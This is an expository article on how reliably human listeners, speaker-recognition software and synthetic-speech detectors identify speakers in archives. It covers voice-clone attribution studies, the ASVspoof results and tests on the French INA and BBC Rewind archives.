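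The researchers compared these answers with those of their own laboratory's E3 system. The system classified 87% of the pairs correctly, and every listener did worse. The speakers were Australian. A Cllr of 1 or more is no better than giving a ratio of 1 every time, and 30 of the 53 Australian listeners, 33 of the 61 North American listeners and 41 of the 55 Spanish-speaking listeners scored in that range.

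In the second *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts* paper, Basu, Weber and colleagues (2023) played clean versions of the recordings to new listeners. In the third, Bali, Basu and colleagues (2024) asked groups of 5 to 12 people to discuss 12 of the original pairs by video call and agree on an answer, as a jury would.

| Recordings | Who listened | System's Cllr | Best human Cllr | Beat the system |
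|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Case quality, 61 pairs | 169 individuals | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Clean, 58 pairs | 106 individuals | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Case quality, 12 pairs | 23 groups | 0.60 | 0.38 | 5 |

The group test put the system at a disadvantage because Bali and colleagues chose pairs from across the whole range of its answers, which made its mistakes an unusually large share of the test. The result also depends on how errors are counted. By a simple count, the system beat 13 groups, tied with eight and lost to two. If answers of 1 don't count as errors, it beat ten, tied with five and lost to eight. Discussion helped the listeners, since the groups' agreed answers were better than the average of their members' separate answers.

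These results are a reason to doubt untrained listeners, but they don't support relying on an archive's software instead. The researchers had calibrated the E3 system on recordings like those in the test, which few archives will have done. People also did better than software in some older studies. Bali and colleagues cite one with sentences shorter than two seconds, where the pooled and calibrated answers of many listeners had a Cllr of 0.425, against 0.737 for an i-vector system. Newer software is better at handling short recordings, but an archive's segments are often only a few seconds long, so a human check may be more useful there than the courtroom experiments suggest. Basu and colleagues also cite two studies in which trained forensic examiners did at least as well as an automatic system.

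### Why confidence is a poor guide

One listener in the 2022 experiment almost always gave a likelihood ratio of 100, in one direction or the other, while another always gave 2. Their Cllr values were 2.29 and 0.93, but the formula for Cllr implies that both were wrong about a third of the time. The first listener's value was higher because they expressed far more certainty, which would have badly misled a court or an archive that trusted it.

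Listeners were also poor judges of their own ability. Before the test, Basu and colleagues asked them to predict what percentage of the pairs they would get right. Most Australians overestimated their score, some by a wide margin, while among people less familiar with the accent, some guessed too high and others too low. After the test, about half of the Australians and North Americans rated their general ability to identify speakers lower than before, although nobody had told them which answers were wrong. A reviewer who checks a single disputed clip has little chance to learn how hard the task is.

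### Familiar voices and voice parades

The courtroom experiments used strangers' voices. An archivist who has heard X on the radio for years has a different task, which researchers call recognition, and might do better.

A study by Hayashi and colleagues gives some reason for caution about relying on human listeners. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* recounts that 798 regular viewers of a VTuber, an online entertainer who performs as an animated character, judged whether pairs of acted voices came from the same person. Their ability to tell same-speaker pairs from different-speaker pairs was scored on a scale where 0 means guessing. When a pair included the voice they followed, viewers scored 0.46, slightly better than guessing. When both voices were unfamiliar, they scored −0.71, which means they said "same person" more often for different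 speakers than for the same speaker.

Familiarity also made viewers more likely to judge that two voices belonged to the same speaker. They did so for 56% of the different-speaker pairs that included the familiar voice and, the published figures imply, for about 73% of the same-speaker pairs. A fan's positive identification would therefore have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. The experiment is preliminary because it had one target voice, one trial per condition and a fixed order. The researchers also acknowledge that viewers' expectations may have affected their answers. Acted voices are harder to recognize than ordinary speech, so an archivist may do much better with a politician's interviews.

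Police sometimes test a witness's memory with a voice parade, in which the witness hears the suspect among several other speakers. They can instead play the suspect's voice alone, but Basu and colleagues report a concern among researchers that a witness who hears only one voice will expect it to be the offender's. A parade also exposes some guesses, because a witness who guesses will often choose someone the police know to be innocent. When there is only one voice, every mistaken "yes" identifies the suspect. An archivist who plays the radio interview and then a sample of X is running a single-voice test.

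### Listening for clones

Listeners have even more trouble with voice clones. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people from two recorded responses each. They played 304 listeners pairs of short clips and asked whether both clips in each pair came from the same person, without mentioning that some voices might be synthetic. When a real clip was paired with a clone of the same speaker, listeners said "same person" about 80% of the time.

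Listeners did much better with real voices. The typical listener said "same person" for every pair of real clips from one speaker, and for only 11% of pairs from two different speakers. This is encouraging because the researchers had used software to pair each speaker with the most similar voice among the other 219, so people can evidently tell apart some voices that software confuses. But the test was easier than an archive's task. The speakers had recorded themselves, so differences between their microphones and rooms may have helped listeners tell them apart, and a gallery of thousands would contain more closely matched voices.

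Another 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each was real or synthetic. They correctly identified 67% of the real clips and 61% of the clones. If the odds that a recording is genuine were 10 to 1, a verdict of "real" from such a listener would raise them to only about 17 to 1 (a likelihood ratio of about 1.7). If 50 of 1,000 recordings were clones, a listener with these error rates would flag about 30 of the clones and 310 of the genuine recordings. Listeners were somewhat more accurate with longer clips. Barrington and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which listeners were right 70–80% of the time, but those studies used less advanced cloning tools.

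More recent studies have had similar results. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that, unlike some synthetic faces, the synthetic voices they tested did not seem more human than real ones. The clones in this study did sound as realistic as human recordings, according to Queen Mary University of London's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*. "Indistinguishable" is probably too strong, because participants in a preregistered study by Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, could still tell real voices from synthetic ones at a rate better than chance. But a reviewer who does only somewhat better than chance can't reliably protect an archive, and automatic detectors have problems too.

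### When the software's name comes first

Most listeners in the courtroom experiments leaned toward answering "different speakers". This tendency persisted when the recordings were clean and when listeners were warned that poor recordings make voices sound less alike. It would make a reviewer cautious about approving names, but it may not carry over to an archivist who opens a transcript labeled "X". The archivist already has a suggested answer, while the listeners were given no name and knew nothing about a case.

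Knowing other facts about a case can change how examiners judge forensic evidence. Morrison and Thompson describe experiments in which fingerprint examiners were less likely to report a match after learning that the suspect had a solid alibi. The effect is strongest when the evidence is ambiguous, as a noisy recording often is. Examiners are not aware of it, so even honest and careful ones can be affected.

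This kind of bias can also make one piece of evidence look like two. The legal scholar Gary Edmond, cited by Basu and colleagues, argues that other evidence in a trial influences how a listener hears a voice, and that the court then treats the listener's opinion as independent support for that evidence. Suppose an archivist learns that a studio diary mentions X, listens to the tape and writes "voice confirmed". A historian may later count the diary and the archivist's note as separate evidence, although the archivist might not have recognized the voice without the diary.

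Basu and colleagues also gave 57 new listeners the E3 system's likelihood ratio for each pair, along with an explanation of the system and its test results. These listeners did better than those who had only the recordings, but none had a lower Cllr than the system alone. The best listener, who stayed close to the system's ratios, had a Cllr of 0.43, compared with the system's 0.42. The improvement therefore came mainly from following the system, and listeners who adjusted its ratios by ear generally made them worse. Because the ratios were mostly reliable, the experiment doesn't show how often listeners would reject one that strongly supported the wrong conclusion.

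The closest evidence on whether human listeners can catch the errors concerns faces. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, studied what happens when police search a large gallery for a face and put the best match in a lineup. They had 104 students memorize a man's face by sorting photographs of him and other men. The students then viewed six photographs, one at a time. In most lineups, the researchers had replaced the man with the person whom face recognition software ranked as most similar to him in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or 24,000 photographs. The other five photographs showed moderately similar people and were the same for every gallery size.

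| Photographs in gallery | Chose the lookalike | Chose any filler | Average per filler |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 6.4% |
| 5,000 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 6.8% |
| 24,000 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 8.5% |

Students chose the lookalike only slightly more often than an average filler with the two smaller galleries, but more than twice as often with the largest. The software had found someone similar enough to mislead people too, so their choosing him did little to confirm the match.

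The effect of gallery size on confidence is less clear. Students who chose anyone from a lineup without the real man rated their confidence at 5.8 out of 10 for the smallest gallery, 5.4 for the middle one and 6.2 for the largest. Only the difference between the middle and largest galleries was statistically significant, and the ratings include choices of fillers, so the researchers' conclusion that larger galleries increase confidence in wrong choices needs more evidence. Confidence averaged 7.5 when the real man was present, so it was somewhat informative. The study used only eight target faces, all of Black men. The largest gallery also differed in more than size, because it came from a later release of the photo database and its lineups used partly different targets.

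The differences between voices and faces could ease this problem or worsen it. An archivist can replay both recordings as often as necessary, while a witness has to rely on memory. However, a telephone line or a worn tape changes how a voice sounds, whereas police photographs have a standard pose. A listener also can't take in two voices at once, as a viewer can two photographs. But any search for the closest match selects for resemblance. If software picks X from 6,000 public figures because he sounds like the guest, a reviewer will probably hear a resemblance even if the guest is someone else.

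### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can add information by comparing the voices before seeing the software's answer. Morrison and Thompson suggest that a case manager give an examiner only the information the task requires. They describe sequential unmasking, in which the examiner receives other information only when a later stage requires it. Some fingerprint laboratories, for example, make examiners mark the features of a blurred print before seeing the suspect's clear one.

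For the radio interview, a colleague could prepare clips of the guest that contain no names or other clues, along with samples of X, of the runner-up and of several similar-sounding people who cannot have been the guest. The reviewer would hear the samples unlabeled and in random order, could answer "none of these", and would write down an answer before seeing the names and scores. The extra voices need to sound about as much like the guest as X does, or X will stand out as the lookalike did in the largest photo gallery. Some mistakes would be obvious because the reviewer would have picked someone who cannot have been the guest, and tests with known speakers would show how often the reviewer approves a wrong name. Two or three reviewers could answer separately and then confer, since discussion improved the answers in Bali and colleagues' experiment.

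Even a blind comparison relies on the same voice that the software misidentified, so the reviewer also needs another kind of evidence, such as a studio diary, a payment record or a remark in the interview that only a former minister could have made. If reviewers chose X in 60% of blind tests when he was the guest and in 10% when the software had picked him wrongly, their choosing him would multiply the odds that he was the guest by six. The diary in the earlier example, which narrowed 10,000 possible guests to ten, multiplied the odds by about 1,100. The reviewer should see the diary only after recording a judgement based on the voice alone. If the voice might be cloned, the reviewer also needs the history of the file, because a good clone of X would pass the blind comparison.

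## What happens when the voice is cloned

When a good clone of someone's voice gets past both the archive's software and a reviewer, the archive correctly identifies whose voice the recording resembles but names the wrong speaker. An archive that suspects a clone therefore needs more than a voice match to establish who spoke.

### Four questions about a fake recording

The table shows four questions an investigator could ask about the cloned confession in the earlier example.

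| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Is the speech synthetic? | Yes |
| Whose voice does it imitate? | X's |
| Which program made it? | The forger's cloning software |
| Who used the program? | The forger |

Only an investigator who learns who used the program has found the person responsible. One who stops at the voice has found the victim.

Software can help with the other three questions. The survey *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) describes systems that sort synthetic speech by the program that made it, with an extra category for programs that were not in their training data. But knowing the program does little to identify the forger if thousands of people use it.

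In voice conversion, someone speaks a sentence and software changes the voice to the target's, so the fake can contain traces of the original speaker. King describes systems that test whether two converted recordings started with the same speaker. That speaker may not be the person who ran the software, and if a forger typed the words instead, there is no original speaker to find. Investigators usually need evidence from outside the recording, such as account records or payments.

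### How often a clone passes as its target

Several researchers have measured how often verification software accepts a cloned voice as the person it imitates. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three freely available systems. At a threshold meant to accept only one impostor in 10,000, the software accepted 43%, 56% and 83% of the clones from the three systems. Their abstract refers to commercial verification systems, but the experiment used a research model, so a bank's product might do better or worse.

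A second experiment suggests that the software errs because the voice imitates a particular person, not because the speech is synthetic. In *Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models via Gradient-Based Inverse Optimization* (2026), a verification system with an equal error rate of 1.0% on real voices accepted 51.7% of synthetic voices made to match a particular person, but only 1.4% of the same program's ready-made voices.

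The error rate also depends on the quality of the clone. *SpoofCeleb* (Jung, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used 23 systems to clone celebrities' voices from the VoxCeleb recordings. One ordinary verification model had an equal error rate of 3.8% when distinguishing the celebrities from other people and 23.4% when distinguishing them from their clones. In separate tests of each cloning system, the rate ranged from about 6% to 65%. At a rate of 65%, the software accepts 65% of the clones but only 35% of the real person's recordings, so a match is evidence that the voice is a clone.

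Whether accepting or rejecting a cloned voice counts as a failure depends on how the software is used. A bank wants it to reject clones, but an actor searching the internet for unauthorized copies of her voice wants it to recognize them.

### The voice actor study

*A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (Shuhei Kato, July 2026) tests whether software can name the person a clone imitates. Kato, an independent researcher, collected about 63 hours of public samples from 1,168 Japanese voice actors and cut them into clips of three or four seconds. He compared eight embedding models and two combinations of models.

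The software misidentified even real voices. In the easiest test, where the gallery included every actor and the software only had to pick the closest voice, the best combination of models picked the wrong actor for about 2.6% of clips. Comparisons between clips of the same original recording lowered this error rate. When Kato excluded them, it rose to 13.0%. Both figures come from tests with only 497 of the actors.

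Kato calls the remaining error a floor because several ways of rescoring the matches reduced it but none removed it. Retraining the embedding models might lower it further, but Kato did not try this. One existing model, trained on Japanese voice actors, misnamed only 1.4% of clips in the easier version of the test. It lost that advantage in the harder version, where it misnamed 13.9%.

Results were worse in an open-set test, in which Kato treated half of about 495 actors as strangers and allowed a 1% false alarm rate. The model trained on voice actors correctly named 47% of the enrolled actors' clips, and a model trained mainly on English-speaking celebrities named 12%. Lin and colleagues' software named 87% at the same false alarm rate with a gallery of 6,000, but it had several voice samples per person and a more ordinary mix of voices.

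Voice actors are hard to identify because one person may perform narration, dialogue and a range of characters. Kato found that this variety was the largest source of difficulty. An archive of radio drama might have many of the same problems. A politician who sounds much the same in every interview would probably be easier to recognize.

The English-trained model was also much worse at naming women than men, misnaming 24.5% of women's clips and 6.3% of men's. The model trained on voice actors misnamed 2.1% of women's clips and 2.9% of men's. Kato had gender labels for only 458 actors, and the size of the gap depends on who else is in the gallery. But both models searched the same gallery, so its make-up alone cannot explain why only one of them misnamed women far more often than men.

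### Clones that point to the wrong actor

For the main experiment, Kato built a gallery of about 1,100 actors who belonged to agencies and used the threshold that gave equal error rates on real recordings. The table shows results for two of the better cloning systems, along with real recordings and voices that imitated nobody.

| Recording and outcome | English-trained model | Model trained on voice actors |
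|---|---:|---:|
| Clone of an enrolled actor: that actor clears the threshold | 51–68% | 68–82% |
| Clone of an enrolled actor: a different actor ranks first and clears it | 18–19% | 2–5% |
| Clone of an outsider: some enrolled actor clears it | 46–54% | 14–18% |
| Real recording of an outsider: some enrolled actor clears it | 49% | 18% |
| Invented voice: some enrolled actor clears it | 17% | 12% |

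The first two rows can overlap, because the right actor may clear the threshold while someone else scores higher.

The outsiders were 65 freelance actors who were not in the gallery. The English-trained model wrongly matched about half of their clones to an actor in the gallery, and it wrongly matched their real recordings about as often. This suggests that the false matches come mainly from a gallery crowded with similar voices, and that synthesis adds little. The comparison is imperfect because many of the real recordings came from YouTube or personal websites, and the difference in sound quality may have lowered their scores.

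Kato calls a match to the wrong actor a "wrongful accusation". Such a match could harm others as well as the named actor. If a company clones actor A's voice with her permission and the software attributes the voice to actor B, B may accuse the company of copying him. In an archive, the same error would credit B with words that neither he nor a clone of his voice ever spoke.

These percentages don't show how often a clone of an ordinary person would match an actor, because the outsiders were also trained performers. The threshold was also too loose for an archive that cared about wrong names, since it let through more than about 10% of wrong matches between real voices.

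When the software misnamed several clones of one actor, it named the same wrong person in 39–65% of those cases, compared with 20–32% expected by chance. Someone who sounds like a frequently cloned actor could therefore be wrongly named again and again.

This problem remains when a system tests one person instead of searching the gallery. In one-to-one tests, a randomly chosen innocent actor matched a clone 3% of the time with the model trained on voice actors and 10% with the English-trained model. The innocent actor whom the clone most resembled matched it 8–43% of the time. An actor who complains about a clone has probably noticed a resemblance, so these higher figures may better reflect the error rate in a real dispute.

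### Invented voices

Some programs can create a voice from a written description, without a recording of anyone. Kato made 60 such voices. The English-trained model matched 17% of them to an enrolled actor, and the model trained on voice actors matched 12%.

The program's developers have not disclosed its training data, so it might have reproduced parts of real actors' voices. Kato thinks coincidence is more likely, because both models should have flagged a copied voice, but they never flagged the same invented one. That evidence is limited, since the models flagged only about 17 voices in total. The false matches were also hard to detect from their scores. On the English-trained model, they typically scored higher than most genuine matches between two recordings of the same actor.

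### Raising the threshold

The table shows how stricter thresholds changed the results for one cloning system. "Recognized" means the cloned actor cleared the threshold, and "wrong actor" means somebody else ranked first and cleared it.

| Wrong matches accepted between real voices | English-trained: recognized | English-trained: wrong actor | Trained on voice actors: recognized | Trained on voice actors: wrong actor |
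|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Over 10% (equal error rate) | 68.2% | 19.0% | 81.8% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 76.1% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 26.8% | 2.1% | 69.7% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 14.2% | 0.3% | 57.1% | 0.0% |

With the English-trained model, a stricter threshold cut wrongful accusations from 19.0% to 0.3%, but it also cut recognition of clones from 68.2% to 14.2%. Kato concludes that no threshold can avoid both kinds of error. The table supports this, but it also shows that the choice of model matters more than the threshold. At the strictest setting, the model trained on voice actors recognized four times as many clones as the English-trained model.

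A threshold chosen for real voices may not suit clones. Kato found that the embeddings of clones were slightly displaced from those of real speech, even though clones of the same actor stayed close together. A genuine recording and a clone that sound equally like the actor can therefore get different scores.

The study is also limited to one profession and one language, and it has a single author. The software used only a similarity threshold, with no clone detector, so the results don't show how a complete system would perform. The clones of enrolled actors came partly from the same audio as their enrollment samples, which probably made them easier to recognize. About a fifth of the actors had also appeared in the better model's training data, though that model also performed better on the rest. Kato does contract work for a company with text-to-speech products and states that the company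 had no part in the research.

### Detecting synthetic speech

A synthetic speech detector measures features of a recording, and a classifier turns the measurements into a score. The classifier learns from genuine speech and from the output of known generators, the programs that produce synthetic speech. According to King, this makes detectors too specific to the generators in their training data. He considers unfamiliar generators the field's hardest problem.

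The table compares results in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The first three rows come from Hong and colleagues and the other two from Jung and colleagues.

| Detector's training data | Test recordings | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Three generators | The same generators, new speakers | 0.83% |
| Three generators | Eight other generators | 24.84% |
| Three generators | The same generators, with background noise | 16.24% |
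| A 2019 collection | SpoofCeleb | 23.51% |
| SpoofCeleb | SpoofCeleb | 2.37% |

Hong and colleagues tested the eight other generators on only 326 clips, so the 25% is a rough figure. Their detector, trained on Mandarin, had error rates of 3.5% and 4.6% on two English collections from 2021, so a new generator may cause more errors than a change of language. Noise was easier to handle, since adding noisy examples to the training data reduced the error rate on noisy recordings from 16.24% to 2.55%.

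Detectors can sometimes identify fake speech from an unfamiliar generator. One of Jung and colleagues' detectors, trained on SpoofCeleb, had error rates of 1.4% or less on five generators that were entirely new to it. Yet its error rate was almost 20% on a variant of a generator from its training data, a result the researchers could not explain. The new generators were trained on the same celebrity recordings as the familiar ones, which may have made them easier to detect than generators trained on other recordings.

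*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition whose test set had 16 types of attack, some of them designed to fool detectors. Two detectors that had worked well in earlier competitions had equal error rates of 29% and 36%. The best entry using only the competition's training data reached 8.6%, and outside data and pretrained models brought the rate as low as 2.6%. *ASASVIcomtech* (Martín-Doñas, Roselló and colleagues, 2024) reports that a detector trained only on the competition's data did poorly, but an ensemble that used pretrained models and extra data was competitive.

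The organizers also applied a threshold fixed in advance, at which several of the leading detectors accepted every fake. The teams had not calibrated their scores, which the rules encouraged but did not require. An archive that used the winning detector with that threshold would have caught no fakes.

Detectors have improved since then. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (Farhadipour, Madikeri and colleagues, 2026) reports equal error rates of 0.03% on SpoofCeleb and 3.60% on ASVspoof 5, after training separately on data from each collection. But *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), a later review of the competition, found that performance fell on the attacks aimed at detectors and on speech compressed by neural networks.

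Fakes in circulation may be harder to detect than those made for a competition. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) describes Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that people encountered on social media and elsewhere. Detectors scored about 50% lower on it than on earlier benchmarks, by a standard measure of how well they separate fake audio from genuine audio. The collection predates the newest generators, so it doesn't test detectors on them.

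### Telephone calls and old tapes

An archive also needs to know how often a detector labels a genuine recording as fake. King points out that every detector does this sometimes, and poor sound quality seems to make it more likely. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) investigated why its detectors did badly on ASVspoof 5. The detector it examined caught nearly all the fakes, and most of its errors were on genuine recordings that had been compressed, some of them extremely.

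The ASVspoof 5 recordings include speech reduced to telephone quality, so the results are a warning for anyone checking radio phone-ins. Less is known about how detectors handle old tapes, such as a worn recording from 1975, because these tests used audiobooks, celebrity videos and other modern recordings. A detector that mistakes compression for synthesis might make the same mistake with hiss, restoration or repeated copying.

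Even a low error rate would produce many false flags in a large archive. Suppose 100 of 100,000 recordings are clones. A detector that makes each kind of error 0.83% of the time would catch about 99 clones and flag about 830 genuine recordings. At an error rate of 24.84%, it would catch about 75 clones and flag almost 25,000 genuine recordings. Any flag on a recording archived before voice cloning existed would be false.

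### Combining the two tests

Spoofing-aware verification tests both whether the voice matches X and whether the speech is genuine, and accepts the recording only if it passes both tests. Some systems run the spoofing detector first and send only recordings that pass to the speaker test. Farhadipour and colleagues instead convert the two results to numbers between 0 and 1 and multiply them, so the product is high only when both are high.

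Researchers have also tried to train one embedding to both recognize speakers and detect clones, but these tasks conflict. For speaker recognition, the embedding should place a good clone of X close to X because the voices are alike, while for detection it should place them far apart. Farhadipour and colleagues therefore use one large speech model for both tasks but adapt it separately for each.

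Combining the tests reduces some errors and increases others. Suppose the two tests have the pass rates in the table, and that passing one does not change the chance of passing the other.

| Recording | Passes speaker test | Passes detector | Passes both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| X | 96% | 96% | 92.2% |
| Another person | 1% | 96% | 0.96% |
| Clone of X | 60% | 25% | 15% |

The detector stops most of the clones that the speaker test would have accepted. But the two tests together reject 7.8% of X's genuine recordings, almost twice as many as either test alone. The detector does almost nothing to prevent confusion between X and other people, because their speech is genuine too.

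In practice, the results of the two tests are unlikely to be independent. The best clones may both sound like X and get past the detector. If every clone that got past the detector also passed the speaker test, 25% would get through instead of 15%. A noisy telephone call might also fail both tests. If the same genuine recordings failed both, the system would reject only 4% of X's recordings. Multiplying two published error rates therefore gives only a rough estimate, and the combined system needs its own test.

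Adding a weak clone detector to speaker verification may achieve little. In ASVspoof 5, Wang and colleagues scored systems on three errors: rejecting the right person, accepting another person and accepting a clone. Lower scores are better, and a system that accepts everything scores 1. Ordinary speaker verification scored 0.687, and adding one of the older detectors reduced this only to 0.681. The best entry scored 0.076.

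These error scores assume that 94% of the recordings are of the target person, 5% are clones and about 1% are of other people. That mix may suit a bank, where most callers are genuine customers, but when an archive is searched for one politician, most of the recordings will be of other people. A system with a low error score in the competition could still attach the wrong name to many of the archive's recordings.

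The combined systems also have trouble with unfamiliar recordings. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026) describes a system trained on SpoofCeleb, with a cost of about 0.04 on that collection but 0.40 on ASVspoof 5. Farhadipour and colleagues' system, which was trained on ASVspoof 5 data, had a cost of 0.092 on ASVspoof 5. The systems differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the training data.

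An average can also hide a high error rate for one voice generator. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) gives separate results for ten types of attack. In the system's default version, the equal error rate between real speakers and their clones ranged from 1.0% to 24.2%. The other versions shown also had error rates above 22% on the hardest type, so adjusting how the speaker and spoof detectors worked together did not solve the problem.

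An archive that uses a combined system should still keep the score for whether the voice matches X separate from the score for whether the recording is genuine. If the two are multiplied, a genuine recording of somebody else (0.1 for match, 0.9 for genuineness) gets the same low result as a synthetic imitation of X (0.9 for match, 0.1 for genuineness). If the system reports only "no match", X would not learn about the clone, which X would want to know about.

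### Why finding no signs of synthesis does not prove a recording genuine

Forensic examiners use software and also look for specific traces of editing or synthesis. 央视新闻's *如何发现隐藏在声音、视频背后的伪造痕迹？* (2026), a July report by China's state broadcaster, follows examiners at the country's Academy of Forensic Science. In one edited recording, the background noise changed partway through a sentence. The examiner, Geng Puyang, concluded that someone had inserted speech from a different device.

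Another recording contained the same short phrase twice, with identical spectrograms. Geng explained that a person could repeat a phrase 100 times without producing the same spectrogram twice, so somebody must have copied and pasted it. Examiners often see cases where an editor has inserted two or three words to change the meaning of a sentence.

One clear trace of this kind can prove that a recording is fake. Geng's colleague Zeng Jinhua said that proving a recording real is hard by comparison. No equivalent trace shows that a recording is genuine, so even after trying all the professional tools available, examiners can report only that they found no signs of AI synthesis or editing. Zeng added that sending a file over a network can reduce its quality and erase many traces of forgery.

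A suspicious recording isn't necessarily fake. The examiners showed a reporter a video call in which software had replaced some of the faces. The person who looked fake was real, but his picture was the least clear. A detector that flags a heavily compressed voice may be wrong for a similar reason, so an examiner needs to find out what caused the flag. King notes that internet calls may use neural networks to compress genuine speech, so a trace of a neural network is not conclusive. A missing watermark or digital signature doesn't show that a recording is fake, since most genuine recordings have never had one.

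The more clones a detector misses, the less an investigator should be reassured when it finds no signs of synthesis. If it wrongly flags 0.83% of genuine recordings and misses 0.83% of clones, that result is about 119 times as likely for a genuine recording as for a clone. If both error rates are 24.84%, as they were for unfamiliar generators in Hong and colleagues' test, it is only about three times as likely.

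In the earlier example of an anonymous clip posted the week before an election, even a perfect voice match left the probability that X spoke at 29%. That probability would rise to about 98% if the clip also passed the more accurate detector, or to about 55% if it passed the less accurate one. These figures assume that the clip's sound quality resembles that of the test recordings. The investigator also may not know which error rate applies, because that depends on which program the forger would have used.

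## What is known about systems in use

Researchers have tested automatic naming of speakers on several real collections of recordings, mostly old broadcasts and public meetings. Companies that sell the technology for meetings and telephone calls have published much less about its errors, and prisons and intelligence agencies have published even less.

### French television news

France's national audiovisual institute, INA, wanted software to find famous speakers in its radio and television archives. *Speech Trax*, by Vallet, Uro and colleagues, describes how INA collected voice samples for it in the mid-2010s. Software read the names shown on screen in about 5,000 hours of television news and assigned each name to whoever was speaking at that moment. The name was right about 72% of the time.

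For people who rarely appeared in the news, INA searched for videos online and gave the searched name to whoever spoke longest. This would mislabel the speaker if, for example, a narrator did most of the talking. *An Effortless Way To Create Large-Scale Datasets For Famous Speakers* (Salmon and Vallet, 2014) had reported "very reliable results" from the captions in a user experiment. But Vallet and colleagues decided that automatic collection alone was not good enough, so people listened to the samples and confirmed or rejected each name. After this check, 2,290 speakers remained, with an average of about three minutes of speech each.

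Even with these checked samples, only about 64% of the names the software gave to individual segments were right in a test with 1,290 speakers, all of them enrolled. The right person was usually among the ten best matches, which helps an archivist choosing from a list but not an archive that publishes the top name automatically.

INA then ran the software on 250 hours of broadcasts from March 2014, and it named 533 people. Vallet and colleagues set a high threshold and describe some of the errors, but give no error rate for these names. The software gave a few people's names to many other voices, apparently because the samples of those people's speech were noisy. It also often named Alain Cayzac when somebody else was being interviewed by telephone, probably because his samples included telephone speech.

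Other French researchers looked for names in the broadcasts themselves. *Unsupervised naming of speakers in broadcast TV* (Poignant, Besacier and colleagues, 2013) compared names shown on screen with names spoken aloud in 24 hours of programs from REPERE, a French competition in recognizing people on television.

| Measure | Names on screen | Names spoken aloud |
|---|---:|---:|
| Names extracted by software that were correct | 95.7% | 73.5% |
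| Names present that software found | 97.7% | 50.0% |
| Extracted mentions of someone who speaks in the same video | 95.8% | 31.5% |
| Speakers whose names software found in the video | 73.5% | 26.7% |

Fewer than a third of the spoken names belonged to someone who spoke in the video, partly because people often talk about others who are absent. This is a problem for radio archives, which have no captions. Captions are less risky, but the software corrected misread names using a list of 175,000 famous people, and four of its 207 corrections were wrong. It could mistake an unknown guest for a minister whose name differs by one letter.

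*Person Instance Graphs for Named Speaker Identification in TV Broadcast* (Bredin, Laurent and colleagues, 2014) reports that adding spoken names to voice samples reduced the error rate on the REPERE programs from 45% to 35%. Both French projects used speaker recognition methods that are now obsolete, so their error rates are a poor guide to current software. Captions and spoken names can still mislead newer systems in the same ways.

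*Advanced Rich Transcription System for Estonian Speech* (2019) came closer to measuring what an archive needs to know. It describes software that learned voices from 6,000 recordings of a news program, using only a list of who appeared in each one. In principle, this works because a voice heard whenever X is listed, and rarely otherwise, probably belongs to X. It could fail if the same reporter always interviews X.

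When people marked the speaker turns in new programs by hand, the software named 75% of the speech correctly, and 96% of the speech that it named had the right name. Errors in automatic diarization lowered these figures to 66% and 93%. Both measures are weighted by speaking time, so they depend heavily on the people who talk most. At a threshold where 95% of names were right, the software recognized only 45% of the speakers.

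### The BBC Rewind archive

Loweimi and colleagues tested more recent software on the Northern Ireland part of BBC Rewind, which has 12,594 videos totaling 409 hours. Nobody had labeled the speakers, so the researchers took names from the short summaries that journalists had written for each video. This gave them about 5,800 names, about 4,400 of which appeared only once.

One test used the voice in each of 523 videos of 38 well-known politicians to search an archive. A result counted as correct if its summary named the same politician. The top result was correct for 74.6% of the searches.

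The researchers then watched the 523 videos and found that in 72 of them, or 14%, the named politician never spoke. One summary, of an interview with William Whitelaw after Bernadette Devlin assaulted Reginald Maudling in the House of Commons, names all three politicians, but neither Devlin nor Maudling is heard. The top result was never correct for these 72 videos. Without them, the software's success rate rose to 86.3%, so more than half of the apparent errors came from the labels.

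The remaining labels may still distort the result, because the researchers checked only the videos they used as queries, not the videos being searched. The test counted an error if the software found a politician speaking in a video whose summary left him out, and a success if it returned a video that showed him silently while somebody else spoke. Loweimi and colleagues argue, plausibly, that archivists would rarely omit or wrongly add a famous politician, but even an accurate summary can name someone who does not speak in the video.

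The researchers also degraded the recordings they searched with but left the archive unchanged. The table shows how often the top result was correct with two widely used embedding models.

| Change to the recording | ECAPA-TDNN | TitaNet-Large |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 86.3% | 86.9% |
| Stored at 8 bits instead of 16 | 83.4% | 84.7% |
| Frequencies above 4 kHz removed | 80.9% | 78.3% |
| Frequencies above 2 kHz removed | 36.8% | 42.6% |
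| Echo of an office | 83.4% | 83.4% |
| Echo of a lecture room | 81.6% | 55.2% |
| Echo of a church | 75.4% | 63.6% |
| Simulated room with a one-second echo | 72.1% | 18.6% |

Removing the frequencies above 4 kHz, much as an old telephone line does, had only a modest effect. Echo affected the two models very differently, although they were almost equally good on the original recordings. An archive that chose between them by testing them on clean studio interviews would not learn that one of them fails in a large hall.

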